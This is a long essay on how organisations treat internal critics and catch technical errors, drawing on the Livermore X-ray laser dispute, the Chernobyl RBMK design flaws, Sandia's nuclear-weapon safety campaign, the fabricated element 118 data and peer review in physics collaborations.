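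Gardner's assistant for laboratory affairs, James Kane, looked into the technical complaint and called it "a valid difference of opinion". The Department of Energy gave the question to George Dacey, a former president of Sandia, another weapons laboratory, and John Foster, a former director of Livermore. According to GAO's summary of their findings, Teller and Wood had been optimistic but had presented their views as their own and not as Livermore's. Dacey thought Batzel was entitled to ask Woodruff not to put his objections in writing, but conceded that written objections would have made the record more complete. Foster reported that the officials who received the claims did not feel misled. That is relevant evidence, although few senior officials would want to admit that Teller had misled them.

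### The review that Congress requested

After the newspaper reports, Representative George Brown, a California Democrat, invited Woodruff to Washington. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Star Wars’ Critic Called to Washington*, Woodruff had wanted to keep his allegations within the university system. Brown then asked GAO to investigate.

In its 1988 review, GAO confirmed that Batzel had preferred to hold back both letters and that Woodruff had not sent them. GAO also found that official statements from Livermore, including Woodruff's, resembled most of the statements he had attacked. For example, a plan Livermore submitted in May 1984 gave much the same timescale as Teller's letter for Excalibur to reach its intended brightness. Woodruff included Super-Excalibur's brightness goal in a presentation to senators six days after he briefed Nitze. The scientists GAO interviewed disagreed about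 the accuracy of Teller's claims. Most of those who gave an opinion on his timetable for Super-Excalibur thought it conceivable or not impossible, especially with considerable support.

This weakens Woodruff's charge that the statements were "technically incorrect", but it does not show that Teller was right. GAO used Livermore's official statements as its standard without checking whether they were accurate. The official forecasts for Excalibur assumed funding that never arrived. Officials began promoting Super-Excalibur's goal shortly after Teller's letters, so some of the agreement between his statements and theirs may reflect his influence. GAO found no official date for achieving that goal, and it did not search Livermore's records for anything like Teller's most striking claim, the laser the size of a desk. Batzel had told a House committee in February 1986 that no data supported that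 claim, though he later added that none refuted it. "Not impossible" is also a low standard, as Woodruff had shown in his unsent letter.

An outside review, released by the American Physical Society in April 1987, was more cautious about directed-energy weapons, which include lasers and particle beams. The Scientist's *APS* reports that the review concluded the technology would have to improve by factors of 100 to 1 million or more to perform acceptably. That range covers several kinds of weapon and does not assess Teller's letters, but it fits Woodruff's view better. Tests of the bomb-driven laser continued until the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and they produced no weapon.

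Representative Pete Stark, another California Democrat, demanded that GAO retract its review as "inaccurate, misleading, and biased". The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reports that GAO refused in 1989. GAO said it had verified that the review accurately reported what the scientists said at the time, though some might since have changed their opinions. That reply answers a charge of misquotation but doesn't make up for the review's narrow scope.

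A House subcommittee under John Dingell looked into claims that GAO had "whitewashed" the affair. Another edition of The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* reports that Dingell's staff accused university lawyers of harassing Livermore employees before and during interviews. The university denied this in a 36-page response.

### What rank, the grievance and Congress achieved

Woodruff's rank got him two hours with Nitze, which few scientists could have arranged, but it may also have made it harder for him to write a letter. A university spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that, in Batzel's view, Woodruff was free to express his own scientific opinions but only the director represented Livermore. Teller did not run the programme and could write as a famous individual, but a letter from Woodruff, the associate director in charge, would look like the laboratory's official position. Livermore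 later planned a written policy on separating official from personal views.

The timing suggests that publicity helped Woodruff more than the grievance procedure did. Six months after he filed his grievance, the university was still reviewing it. After the grievance leaked, the university promised him a job of "suitable" status within days of the first newspaper reports, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress Probes Report That Teller Gave Misleading ‘Star Wars’ Data*. In December 1987 he became head of Livermore's treaty verification programme, just as a new American–Soviet arms agreement made that work more important. He called the appointment "a good move for everybody" in the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1987).

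Brown's intervention made Woodruff's corrections and Batzel's reasons public, with the secret figures removed. GAO had not tried to determine who was right, so the intervention did not settle that question.

A week after the review came out, Energy Secretary John Herrington visited Livermore. In *Energy Secretary Warns Weapons Scientists Not to Disagree in Public*, the Los Angeles Times reports that he supported free expression within the laboratory but said "all this needs to be fought out inside the lab" and "I put my money on Dr. Teller." Woodruff had already kept the dispute out of the newspapers for nearly four years. He told the Times that he had noticed "subtle" attempts to keep information from him in his new job, and that he had put his house up for sale in case his position became untenable.

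The case is an imperfect guide to how Livermore would treat a safety concern. Trying to build a weapon tends to expose exaggerated claims about it, but a false assurance about a rare accident can go unchallenged for decades. A manager might also be more reluctant to hold back a warning that lives were at risk than one about exaggerated claims.

Two later Livermore employees, Les Miklosy and Luciana Messina, also depended on the university's procedure. They said they were forced out for raising safety concerns about the National Ignition Facility, a giant laser for fusion research. In 2008 the California Supreme Court dismissed their lawsuit because the university had already considered their retaliation complaint, according to Physics Today's *State supreme court dismisses LLNL whisteblower lawsuit* (2008). The court based its ruling on the wording of the state's whistleblower law, not on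 whether the laser was safe. Justice Kathryn Werdegar urged the legislature to revisit the law. POGO's *Court Rules Against University of California Whistleblowers* quotes her as writing that protection is "illusory" if the organization that tried to silence an employee also makes the final decision on the retaliation claim.

Two Livermore security officers, Charles Quinones and Mathew Zipoli, did get a decision from outside the laboratory. They said it had fired them for whistleblowing, and an independent arbitrator heard their grievance. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2004), the arbitrator accepted the laboratory's reasons for disciplining them but reduced the penalty for Zipoli, who returned to work in 2003.

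## What happened where no outside body could check the designers? The Chernobyl reactor

When Livermore's director held back Woodruff's letters, a congressman could still ask for an investigation, but Soviet engineers who worried about a reactor in the same years had nobody comparable to turn to. On 26 April 1986, the fourth reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded seconds after an operator pressed the button that should have shut it down. The institutes responsible for the reactor had known for more than two years that its shutdown system could briefly raise the power.

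### Who controlled the reactor

The reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet type with a core of graphite blocks cooled by ordinary water. The Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the Soviet nuclear weapons complex, was in charge of the design. Its Kurchatov Institute in Moscow supervised the science, and its design bureau, NIKIET, was the chief designer. The Ministry of Energy ran the Chernobyl plant.

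Most of the documentary evidence comes from *The Chernobyl Accident* (INSAG-7, 1992), a report by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency. It includes the report of a Soviet commission led by the engineer Nikolai Steinberg, which found that the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the Ministry of Medium Machine Building until 1984. Soviet rules required designers to list every way in which a reactor departed from the safety standards. The designers of Chernobyl's third and fourth reactors listed none, although the design broke at least nine articles of the nuclear safety regulations. The regulator approved their safety report in 1975.

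A critic could not easily appeal to anyone above the institutes either. The Kurchatov Institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, was also president of the Academy of Sciences, the country's highest scientific body, according to Military Review's *Chernobyl notebook. Part 2*.

### Steam and graphite

The water in an RBMK cools the fuel and absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the chain reaction going. If the power rises, more water boils. Steam absorbs fewer neutrons than the water it replaces, so the chain reaction speeds up and makes more heat and steam. Engineers call this a positive void coefficient (a "void" is a steam bubble). In most Western power reactors, the chain reaction depends on water to slow the neutrons, so boiling tends to reduce the power.

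In an RBMK, other effects outweighed the effect of the steam at high power but not at low power, because a small rise in power then produced a much larger volume of steam. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who ran the test at Chernobyl and later went to prison, explained this in Nuclear Engineering International. The designers had no calculations or measurements of the steam effect below half power. They had calculated that the reactor would shut itself down if a main pipe burst and all the water boiled away, but later calculations showed that it would run out of control.

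The control rods had a separate flaw. Operators slowed the reactor by lowering neutron-absorbing rods into water-filled channels. On most rods, a graphite section 4.5 metres long hung below the absorber and kept water out of the channel when the rod was up. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water.

1. When an operator raised a rod completely, its graphite section sat in the middle of the seven-metre core, with about 1.25 metres of water above it and the same below.
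2. When the rod started down, the graphite pushed the water out of the bottom of the channel, and the chain reaction there sped up.
3. The absorber was entering the top of the core at the same time, but the core was so large that its top and bottom could behave almost like separate reactors.
4. The rods moved at 0.4 metres a second, so the graphite needed about three seconds to push out the water (1.25 ÷ 0.4 ≈ 3.1). Full insertion took 18 seconds.

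The danger depended on how many rods the operators had raised. Their instructions required them to shut down the reactor if the core held the equivalent of fewer than 15 rods. Calculations after the accident showed that with about 30 rods in the core, the shutdown system strongly reduced the chain reaction, but with 7 it increased the reaction for the first eight seconds. Investigators later put the number during the test at 6 to 8.

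The operators broke the 15-rod rule, but they thought it was there to help them keep the power even across the core. Nobody had told them that the shutdown system depended on it. The computer that worked out the number was about 50 metres from the control desk and took 10 to 15 minutes. That night the power had fallen almost to zero, and the operators had brought it back to only 200 megawatts instead of the planned 700. This also put the reactor in the range where steam had the most effect.

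### What the institutes knew

On 30 November 1975 a fuel channel failed at the first RBMK, near Leningrad, and radioactive material escaped. Officials blamed a manufacturing defect. But a ministry commission set up the following May discussed the steam effect and asked for new calculations to test whether the emergency system was adequate. The Kurchatov Institute wanted an additional, faster shutdown system. The designers made some changes, including richer fuel and better automatic controls, and Dyatlov dates the limits on raising rods to the same period. They did not install a fast shutdown system until after Chernobyl.

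The ministry did not tell operators at other plants what had really happened. Chernobyl's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, told Soviet leaders in 1986 that his staff had not known of the Leningrad accident. Borec (2005) recalls in *Jak jsme připravovali výbuch Černobylu* that a group of Chernobyl operators went to train at Leningrad the month of the accident, so a few of the staff may have heard about it informally.

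In late 1983 physicists starting up new reactors at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl measured the rod effect directly. On 23 December the Kurchatov Institute warned in a letter that a shutdown after a drop in power might speed up the chain reaction, and that closer analysis would probably reveal "other dangerous situations". It proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting the number that operators could raise completely.

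NIKIET's letter of 2 February 1984 was calmer in tone. Y. M. Cherkashov, a deputy head of NIKIET, signed it, although Forgotten Chernobyl, a website that published a translation, credits it to operators at Ignalina. He called the effect "a known phenomenon" and wrote that it had never appeared when all the rods dropped together, because dozens of them were always partly inserted. He suggested several redesigns and a rule that operators should fully raise no more than 150 rods and keep the others at least half a metre into the core. The letter went to Bryukhanov, the heads of other RBMK plants, and V. A. Sidorenko at the Kurchatov Institute, who by 1986 was one of the regulator's leaders.

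Nobody added the 150-rod limit to the operating instructions. Steinberg's commission thought the limit would have been too weak, because operators could have obeyed it with the equivalent of only three to five rods in the core. Cherkashov's letter also did not mention the 15-rod minimum, so a plant director who read it would not have learned that breaking that rule could make the shutdown system dangerous. Bryukhanov later said he had not known the reason for the rule.

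The measurements may have made the problem look minor. Lowering 24 emergency rods at Ignalina had added only about 3% of the reactivity needed to make a reactor's power run away almost instantly. According to Dyatlov, calculations suggest the rods at Chernobyl added roughly the full amount. The IAEA group reports a widespread belief that the conditions for a large effect would never occur.

There is much less evidence that individual physicists gave warnings. Some accounts say that V. P. Volkov of the Kurchatov Institute warned of the danger before the accident. The only work by Volkov that Steinberg's commission cites is a 1987 report, which blames the reactor's scientific managers for misunderstanding the steam effect and calls such an accident "inevitable". The report shows that an insider criticized the institute in writing, but it dates from a year after the explosion, so it is not evidence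 of an earlier warning. Russian Life (2016) quotes the historian David Marples, who wrote that several Kurchatov scientists had expressed concern about the RBMK. This is plausible but general and second-hand. The 1976 resolution and the 1983 letter are much better documented, because an official commission quoted and dated both, but each records an institute's position rather than an individual dissenter's.

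None of these documents mentions anyone being penalized for raising the rod problem. Specialists described the danger, their description reached people who could fix it, and the chief designer agreed that the rods needed changing.

### One account for the Politburo, another for Vienna

The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed the accident on 3 July 1986, according to secret working notes translated in the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986). Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, put most of the blame on the operators but described both design flaws. He reported that the steam effect was twice as strong as the designers had projected, called RBMK reactors "potentially dangerous" and recommended that the country start no new ones. Alexander Meshkov, the first deputy minister of Medium Machine Building, insisted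 that the reactor was safe if operators followed the rules. Mikhail Gorbachev, the party leader, replied that the ministry had been repeating this for 30 years and had escaped scientific, state and party control.

Less than eight weeks later, Soviet scientists led by Valery Legasov of the Kurchatov Institute described the accident to foreign experts in Vienna. They acknowledged the steam effect but left out the rod flaw, and they attributed the disaster to an extremely unlikely series of rule violations by the operators. The IAEA's advisory group found this explanation plausible, did not look for others, and repeated it in its first report, INSAG-1, that September.

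In an interview with Nuclear Engineering International, Steinberg said the Kurchatov Institute had already examined 13 possible causes in May and June and kept only one, the descending rods combined with the steam effect. The same institute then prepared the Vienna account. Steinberg does not know why, but assumes the ministry persuaded the government to protect the industry's reputation.

Some foreign analysts found that the steam effect alone could not easily reproduce the power surge that the Soviet scientists had described, so they looked for another contributing cause. Western researchers were apparently the first to suggest publicly that the rods had contributed. Soviet experts admitted the rods' effect at another Vienna conference in 1987, but still held the operators mainly responsible.

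### How Steinberg got the data

Steinberg had been chief engineer at Chernobyl and restarted its surviving reactors before joining the regulator. In 1989 he told its chairman, Vadim Malyshev, that the evidence contradicted the Vienna account. One of the regulator's inspectors, Alexander Yadrikhinsky, had reached the same conclusion. Malyshev agreed to an investigation but warned that it could have serious political consequences.

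Managers at NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute refused to give the commission the reactor's recorded data or the operators' logs. But prosecutors had collected the same material for the criminal case against the plant's staff, and the deputy chairman of the Soviet Supreme Court let the commission use it. The papers were radioactive, so the court kept them in a separate room, where Steinberg's team read and copied them. Specialists had also decoded the Chernobyl computer's records on a similar machine at the Smolensk plant.

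Many people inside the institutes helped even though their managers would not. Steinberg said that specialists from the Ministry of Medium Machine Building produced "the lion's share" of the important research, some of it at his request. Kurchatov employees gave crucial support. A pump design bureau calculated that the cooling pumps had worked normally until the surge, which ruled out a rival explanation. Boris Dubovsky, a veteran of the ministry's early reactors, reviewed the draft with colleagues at an institute in Obninsk. Georgiy Kopchinsky, a senior government official who could not openly support the work, telephoned managers and asked them not to obstruct it.

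The commission reported in 1991, and INSAG-7 reversed several of the charges against the operators the next year:

| INSAG-1 (1986) | INSAG-7 (1992) |
|---|---|
| The rules forbade steady operation below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed before the accident |
| An operator's error made the power collapse before the test | The cause is unknown, and the control system may have failed |
| An automatic shutdown that the operators had blocked would have saved the reactor | The procedures allowed them to block it, and it might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
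| The operators left too few rods in the core | They did, but they did not know how this affected the shutdown system |

INSAG-7 still condemned the operators for changing the test on the spot when they could not reach the planned power. It also said that nobody knew for certain what had started the surge, but called it "reprehensible" that such a flaw had gone uncorrected for so long.

Dyatlov went further and called the design the "sole reason" for the accident. He had an obvious interest in saying so, and Steinberg, a former Chernobyl engineer, was not neutral either, so the designers' own admissions are important. The directors of NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute helped write a second report, also printed with INSAG-7, which Steinberg says agrees with his in all essentials. Chernobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident* adds that in 1993 the chief designer's organization published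 results showing that the reactor as originally designed could have destroyed itself at low power, even in an accident it should have withstood.

### Concentration, money, secrecy or the party?

Shcherbina conceded to the Politburo that "monopolism" in the industry was high, and Steinberg blames the ministry's "absolute immunity from external oversight, criticism or competition". But the Soviet Union differed from other countries in so many ways that concentration in the industry cannot be the whole explanation.

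Economic pressure explains much about the reactor. Planners rated the RBMK worst of three candidates for Chernobyl on engineering and economic grounds, but chose it because the equipment was available. Soviet industry could not mass-produce the large steel vessels that the main alternative needed. The strong steam effect came partly from trying to get more energy out of each load of fuel. Designers avoided sudden full shutdowns in most emergencies because the electricity grid relied on the plants. Bryukhanov received double pay for meeting his production quota. Money is a less convincing reason for leaving the 150-rod limit out of the instructions, since including it required no new equipment. The authorities announced their main safety measures within six weeks of the explosion, including a doubling of the 15-rod minimum, though Shcherbina expected these measures to make the plants less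 economical.

The designers knew about the Leningrad accident and the rod flaw but did not act on the information. Secrecy kept the accident from the operators and the flaw from foreign experts.

One-party rule removed the outsiders who might have forced the designers to act. Until 1975, the American Atomic Energy Commission also promoted the reactors it regulated, but its critics could question its staff at public hearings. Soviet leaders did have some sources outside the ministry. The UMD Digital Archive's *List of Reports about the Chernobyl Atomic Energy Station* (1986) includes a KGB report from February 1979 on shortcomings in the plant's construction. The KGB could report bad building work, but judging the reactor's physics required experts, most of whom worked for the ministry. Officials rejected even the warnings of Nikolai Dollezhal, the RBMK's chief designer, who had objected to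 building so many reactors together near cities. According to the National Security Archive notes, the leaders of both ministries considered his warnings unfounded, and a memorandum dismissed them as exaggerated and unofficial.

The IAEA group believes that an independent review would "surely" have exposed the design flaws. That may be so for the steam effect at low power, which nobody had analysed properly, partly because Soviet computer models were poor. But the rod flaw had already been exposed by 1983, and no regulator was able to stop the reactors from running until NIKIET changed the rods or the plants limited their use. Concentration in one ministry explains this well, because the regulator had belonged to the ministry until 1984 and was still weak in 1986.

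The design institutes' dominance is a poorer explanation for the false account given in Vienna and the years it took to correct it. NIKIET and the Kurchatov Institute were just as dominant in 1990 as in 1986, and they still refused to share their data. But by then Gorbachev had loosened political control, the regulator had hired engineers who knew the reactor, and a court outside the ministry held another copy of the evidence.

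## Did rival laboratories catch each other's mistakes?

Nobody outside the Soviet nuclear ministry had the data to check the designers of the Chernobyl reactor. American weapons designers, by contrast, have worked in two competing laboratories since 1952, and physicists in several countries race to create new chemical elements. A second laboratory can give critics somewhere else to work and give the field another team that can test a claim with its own data. A field can have either benefit without the other, though people often treat them as one.

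### How Livermore began

*Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker 1993) calls the usual account of the laboratory's founding partisan and incomplete. In that account, Edward Teller and the Air Force forced a second weapons laboratory on an Atomic Energy Commission that wanted to protect Los Alamos. Hacker was Livermore's own historian, but his version does not especially flatter the laboratory.

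In 1950 the physicist Ernest Lawrence took over a disused naval air station at Livermore, California, to build a giant accelerator for making nuclear materials. The accelerator never ran reliably, and prospectors soon found enough American uranium to make it unnecessary. Some of Lawrence's young Berkeley physicists had also used the site to prepare measurements for a 1951 nuclear test, which went very well. Oppenheimer and the Commission's chairman, Gordon Dean, had opposed a second laboratory. They later testified that the available site and staff had helped change their minds.

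Livermore opened in September 1952 with 123 people and a budget of $600,000, mainly to make measurements for Los Alamos. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes Livermore as set up to compete with Los Alamos by pursuing deliberately different designs. Hacker finds no such precise mission at the start. In both accounts, the aim was more and better weapons, and catching Los Alamos's mistakes was at most a side effect.

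Los Alamos tested the first hydrogen bomb only two months after Livermore opened, so the rivalry can have done little to speed up the work beyond the prospect of a competitor. Washington Monthly nevertheless reports that historians credit the competition with producing the bomb sooner. Livermore's tests in 1953 and 1954 exposed mistakes in its first designs without any help from Los Alamos. The devices exploded so weakly that some observers called them "fizzles".

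### Checking weapons without exploding them

Since the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992, weapon designers have relied on simulations, old test data and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, so review by other experts has become much more important.

Each year the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore sign letters assessing the weapons for which their laboratories are responsible. Since 2008 they have used the following procedure, described by the National Academies:

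1. The director chooses questions about the safety, reliability or effectiveness of a weapon.
2. A team at the other laboratory studies the weapon using its own computer models. The two teams share their methods and results.
3. The outside team reports directly to the director who asked for the review.
4. The weapon's own designers respond, and the director considers both views when writing the letter.

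No money depends on the result, which makes it easier for scientists to be frank. But the outside team's report is only for the director's use. The procedure would work less well under a director like Roger Batzel, who discouraged written objections. Under a separate law of 2003, "red teams" drawn from all three weapons laboratories must also challenge the assessments. (The third is Sandia, which designs the non-nuclear parts, such as the arming and firing systems.)

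The National Academies judged peer review at the three laboratories "healthy and robust". Each takes part in about 800 weapons-related reviews a year, roughly half of them purely internal. In one success, Los Alamos and Livermore compared their different models of how plutonium behaves under pressure and resolved some long-standing disagreements. But the laboratories themselves supplied examples of success like this one, and nobody can count the errors that every reviewer missed. Los Alamos and Livermore also had no written rules for most of their reviews.

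Some observers worried that the two laboratories were becoming too alike as staff moved between them and officials encouraged them to share computer programs. An error in a shared program can affect both teams' results.

Sandia has no American counterpart with the same range of expertise. Its in-house reviewers once missed a mathematical error in a safety signal. A reviewer from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it.

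### Peurifoy and the burnt circuit boards

Sandia's best-known safety campaign began inside the laboratory. In 1961 a bomber carrying two hydrogen bombs broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina. The physicist Sidney Drell later wrote that a single switch, which happened to stay off, had prevented a full nuclear explosion. Bomber crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered plutonium. In 1968 the Pentagon set a limit of one in a million on the chance that a warhead would explode in an accident.

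Sandia engineers under Stan Spray then burned, baked and crushed weapon parts to see how they would fail. They found that charring could turn a fibreglass circuit board from an insulator into a conductor. Solder that was supposed to melt and break a circuit could also flow back and reconnect it. By 1972 Sandia had two remedies, which the House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990) explains:

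- **A safer electrical system.** Two "strong links" keep the weapon from arming until one receives a code from the operator and the other senses motion that matches the weapon's intended flight. A "weak link" beside them breaks the circuit if a fire heats it beyond a set temperature.
- **Less sensitive explosives.** Ordinary explosives around the plutonium are likely to detonate in a plane crash or fire, while the new kind is much harder to set off. However, it has only about two thirds of the energy per pound, so the warhead must be heavier for the same yield.

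Bob Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973 and required the new electrical system in all new designs. He also wanted the military to modify or retire older weapons. *Case study reducing catastrophic risk from inside the US*, an essay based partly on interviews with participants, reports that some Sandia managers objected that modifying old weapons would imply that Sandia had made mistakes, and would take money from research. They also expected new weapons to replace the old ones eventually.

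In 1974 Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, sent a letter to Washington describing the concerns. Peurifoy recalled that "fireworks erupted" because officials could no longer deny knowing about the problem. One of them, the former Sandia engineer Don Cotter, replied, "It's our stockpile. We think it's safe."

From 1975 Spray brought burnt circuit boards to briefings, and by 1990 more than 5,000 people from outside Sandia had attended one. Peurifoy and his colleague Bill Stevens also refused to approve new weapons that lacked the safer electrical system. The first bombs with the system entered service in 1976 or 1977, but the older weapons stayed on alert. In 1980 a bomber loaded with nuclear missiles caught fire in North Dakota, and the wind happened to blow the flames away from the missiles.

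Peurifoy helped recruit Gordon Moe, a former Sandia engineer and White House adviser, to lead a government safety review in 1988. Moe's panel warned that the risk of an accident was unacceptably high, but the officials he briefed did little. The next year Senator John Glenn visited Sandia, listened to Peurifoy for half an hour and took the matter to the energy secretary. In spring 1990 the Washington Post published articles for which Peurifoy was a key source. That June, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney stopped alert bombers from carrying the type of missile involved in the North Dakota fire.

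The House Armed Services Committee had meanwhile asked Drell to lead a panel of three physicists. In December 1990 the panel reported that serious problems known for at least a decade had gone unattended. An earlier task force had found it "distressing" that the government identified safety improvements in 1973 but did not begin modifying weapons until 1984. Drell's panel blamed budgets that gave priority to new weapons. It also criticized the two existing safety groups, because the armed service that used a weapon always chaired them and most of their members reported to that service.

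The panel recommended the safer electrical system for every weapon. It also recommended less sensitive explosives and fire-resistant plutonium cores for every bomb and cruise missile carried by aircraft. In any dispute, it said, officials should have to show that a weapon was safe, not just that there was no evidence of danger. It also said each weapon should have a red team that could take unresolved objections to the secretaries of defense and energy. By 1995, *Nuclear Weapons Safety*, published by the Los Alamos Study Group, an advocacy organization, judged that the panel's concerns had mostly been resolved, partly by retiring weapons.

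### Why could Peurifoy keep going?

No rival laboratory found the electrical danger or offered Peurifoy a refuge. His rank probably helped him more than rivalry between laboratories did. He could insist on safer new weapons without first winning the argument about old ones, and in 1983 Sandia made him a vice president. He also had the 1968 standard to cite and test results that visitors could see for themselves.

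Sandia's interests help explain why Peurifoy succeeded with new weapons so much sooner than with old ones. Sandia had invented the safety devices, so installing them in new weapons suited the laboratory, whereas modifying old weapons threatened its research budget. Peurifoy also worked within the secrecy rules for most of the campaign, which gave his opponents less reason to attack his clearance. He regularly gave technical advice to high-level studies, and Moe and Glenn could repeat his concerns with much less fear of reprisal, since, as Moe recalled, "there was really no way they could affect me".

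Peurifoy faced some hostility. He said Sandia and officials in Washington had "abused" Fowler over the letter, and he apparently received a poor performance rating in 1989, the year he briefed Glenn. The case study found no specific occasion when he was at risk of dismissal. He later told the journalist Eric Schlosser that he wished he had been braver.

Most of the details come from Peurifoy's allies. Stevens headed Sandia's nuclear safety department and wrote the laboratory's history of the subject, *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (2001). The case study relies on that history, Schlosser's book, and interviews with Spray and Moe. The managers who resisted might describe their reasons differently, but the government reviews independently confirmed the long delay. Because Peurifoy was protected from dismissal, he could keep raising his warning for 17 years,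 but the weapons he worried about stayed in service during that time.

### The discovery of element 118

The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory had rivals with their own accelerators. In 1999 its physicists fired krypton ions at lead and announced that they had made element 118, the heaviest element yet. They reported three atoms, each identified by a chain of radioactive decays at one spot in a detector. The decays closely matched a theorist's predictions.

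Laboratories in Germany, Japan and France looked for element 118 and found nothing, according to Physics Today's *Element 118 Bows Out* (2001). Berkeley's own repeat runs in 2000 also failed. But a failed search for something so rare is hard to interpret. By a later estimate, the 1999 runs used about 1.6 billion billion krypton ions and the 2000 runs at the same energy used 2 billion billion. If every ion had the same chance of producing a detectable atom, the probability that three atoms would all appear in the 1999 runs would be (1.6 ÷ 3.6)³, or about 9%, which is suspicious but hardly conclusive. The foreign results strengthened the case against the discovery but could not show what had gone wrong at Berkeley.

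In January 2001 a group of Berkeley physicists from outside the team recommended an independent analysis of all the data, but nobody appears to have carried it out until June. That spring Victor Ninov, who had done the 1999 analysis, announced another decay chain. By then his colleagues could search the data with their own programs, and they could not find the new chain. They then searched the 1999 data and could not find the original three chains either.

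Berkeley Lab announced the retraction in July 2001 in *Results of Element 118 Experiment Retracted*. The journal that had published the discovery refused to print a retraction without Ninov's signature, and did not publish one from the other 14 authors until July 2002. Those authors posted their own version, *Non-Observation of the Production of Superheavy Nuclei in the Reaction of 86Kr*, in which they explained that the chains were "not in the original data files".

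A formal investigation by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory concluded that Ninov had fabricated data. A text editor's recovery file showed that someone had created one of the chains by changing recorded times and adding entries. A log from April 1999, made within days of the first run, showed none of the chains that Ninov reported from that run. His colleagues said he was the only team member who could use the analysis program in 1999. Ninov denied fabricating anything, and the laboratory dismissed him in May 2002.

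The investigators found it "incredible" that no collaborator had traced the claimed atoms back to the raw data, a check that needed no special expertise. Albert Ghiorso, a veteran member of the team, explained in Physics Today's *Lawrence Berkeley Lab Concludes that Evidence of Element 118 Was a Fabrication* (2002) that "you tend to trust the group's best guy to do it right." There is no sign that anyone had raised doubts before publication and been silenced.

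The German laboratory, GSI, had made a similar mistake. Ninov had been in charge of its data analysis in the mid-1990s, before he moved to Berkeley. When GSI's physicists rechecked their old experiments in 2001, they found that two published decay chains were not in the raw data, although their main discoveries still stood. Rival laboratories gave Berkeley a reason to doubt its result, but Berkeley and GSI each had to reopen the original data to find the false entries. A team from Livermore and the Russian laboratory at Dubna later made element 118 using a different reaction, according to The New York Sun's *Researchers*.

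### Another employer or another set of data?

GSI and the other foreign laboratories could test Berkeley's claim even if they would not have hired a Berkeley critic. Likewise, Los Alamos physicists helped expose the faulty X-ray laser measurements, but this did not protect Woodruff's position at Livermore.

Weapons designers can sometimes move to the rival laboratory. Bruce Goodwin left Los Alamos for Livermore in 1985 and later ran Livermore's nuclear weapons programme, according to Slate's *A Nuclear Family Rivalry*. He moved to work with a renowned designer, not to escape punishment. Neither Woodruff nor Peurifoy found safety by joining a competitor. Moving staff can also make two teams less independent. GSI and then Berkeley, for example, both relied on Ninov's analysis.

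A scientist who changes laboratories still works under the Department of Energy, whose National Nuclear Security Administration oversees all three weapons laboratories. Another committee of the National Academies found persistent mistrust between the agency and the laboratories' scientists, and no clear way to settle technical disputes. In one case, agency headquarters tried to overrule a laboratory's scientific judgement about how to do a task, and a congressional report opposed the order.

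### What rivalry costs

Running two laboratories means paying for some work twice. Sybil Francis's thesis *Warhead politics* describes an informal rule against duplication, which limited this cost by encouraging Livermore and Los Alamos to pursue different designs. But an independent check has to repeat some work. In 1996 and 1997, two separate teams examined every part of the W76 submarine warhead. The laboratories then replaced this method with smaller reviews that seemed less cumbersome.

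Rivals can also dismiss a valid warning as hostility. Near the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists judged that Los Alamos's W88 warhead was unsafe and advised against building it. Washington Monthly reports that Los Alamos took this as an insult, and that Livermore was wrong. That verdict seems too confident, because Drell's panel also raised safety questions about the W88. The warhead used the more sensitive explosive and sat close to a rocket motor whose fuel could detonate. The panel asked the government to consider redesigning the missile, though it didn't declare the warhead unsafe.

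Competition for a contract gives each team a reason to hide its doubts. In the Reliable Replacement Warhead competition of the mid-2000s, the teams criticized each other's designs in front of the officials who would choose between them. Both designs improved, but the National Academies found that the competition left deep resentment. The Academies recommended that competing scientists review each other's work, and have a chance to respond, before presenting the work to customers.

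But rivalry can make outsiders better informed. The anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who studies the weapons laboratories, told Washington Monthly that he asks people at Los Alamos about problems with Livermore's giant laser, and people at Livermore about problems at Los Alamos. This works only if the rival laboratory's staff know enough to judge and the information isn't secret.

Laboratories competing for money also have a reason to promise too much. In 1956 Teller offered the Navy a hydrogen bomb between a tenth and a twentieth of the size that others thought possible. Livermore did produce a warhead small enough for the Polaris submarine missile, and the promise established the laboratory's reputation. Teller's later promises about the X-ray laser were not fulfilled.

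Peurifoy thought officials used calls for better safety, among other claims, to justify pointless spending on nuclear weapons. A tribute to him from Nuclear Watch New Mexico (2019) quotes his list of these claims, which includes "Safety must be improved." He wrote, "I challenge each of these claims."

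## How do large physics collaborations treat members who disagree?

A physics collaboration cannot fire a member who disagrees with a result, but it controls the data and decides what to publish. Most physics errors endanger nobody, but disputes over them are easier to judge than safety disputes because later experiments usually show within a few years who was right.

### From working group to journal

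CMS, one of the two largest collaborations at CERN, has about 3,000 scientists. In a description dating from 2011, CMS sets out the path of a typical result:

1. **Proposal.** Physicists present an idea to the conveners of a working group, such as the one on the Higgs boson. If the conveners agree, the topic goes into a database that every member can search, and others may join.
2. **Pre-approval.** The team shows its analysis to all members at least a week before presenting it. A review committee, typically of three people, then takes over from the working group.
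3. **Approval.** The team freezes its documentation two weeks before another talk, at which any member can ask questions. The committee approves the analysis or asks for more work.
4. **Collaboration-wide review.** Everyone who will sign the paper can comment on the draft.
5. **Final reading.** The team and the committee go through the whole paper before it goes to a journal.

CMS also assigns drafts to particular institutes, because when 3,000 people may comment, each can assume that somebody else will. CERN's own CMS team gets a draft every four to six weeks, according to its *CMG Journal Club procedure for institutional CWR reviews*. Two volunteers, usually a staff member and a younger fellow, present the paper to their group and collect comments.

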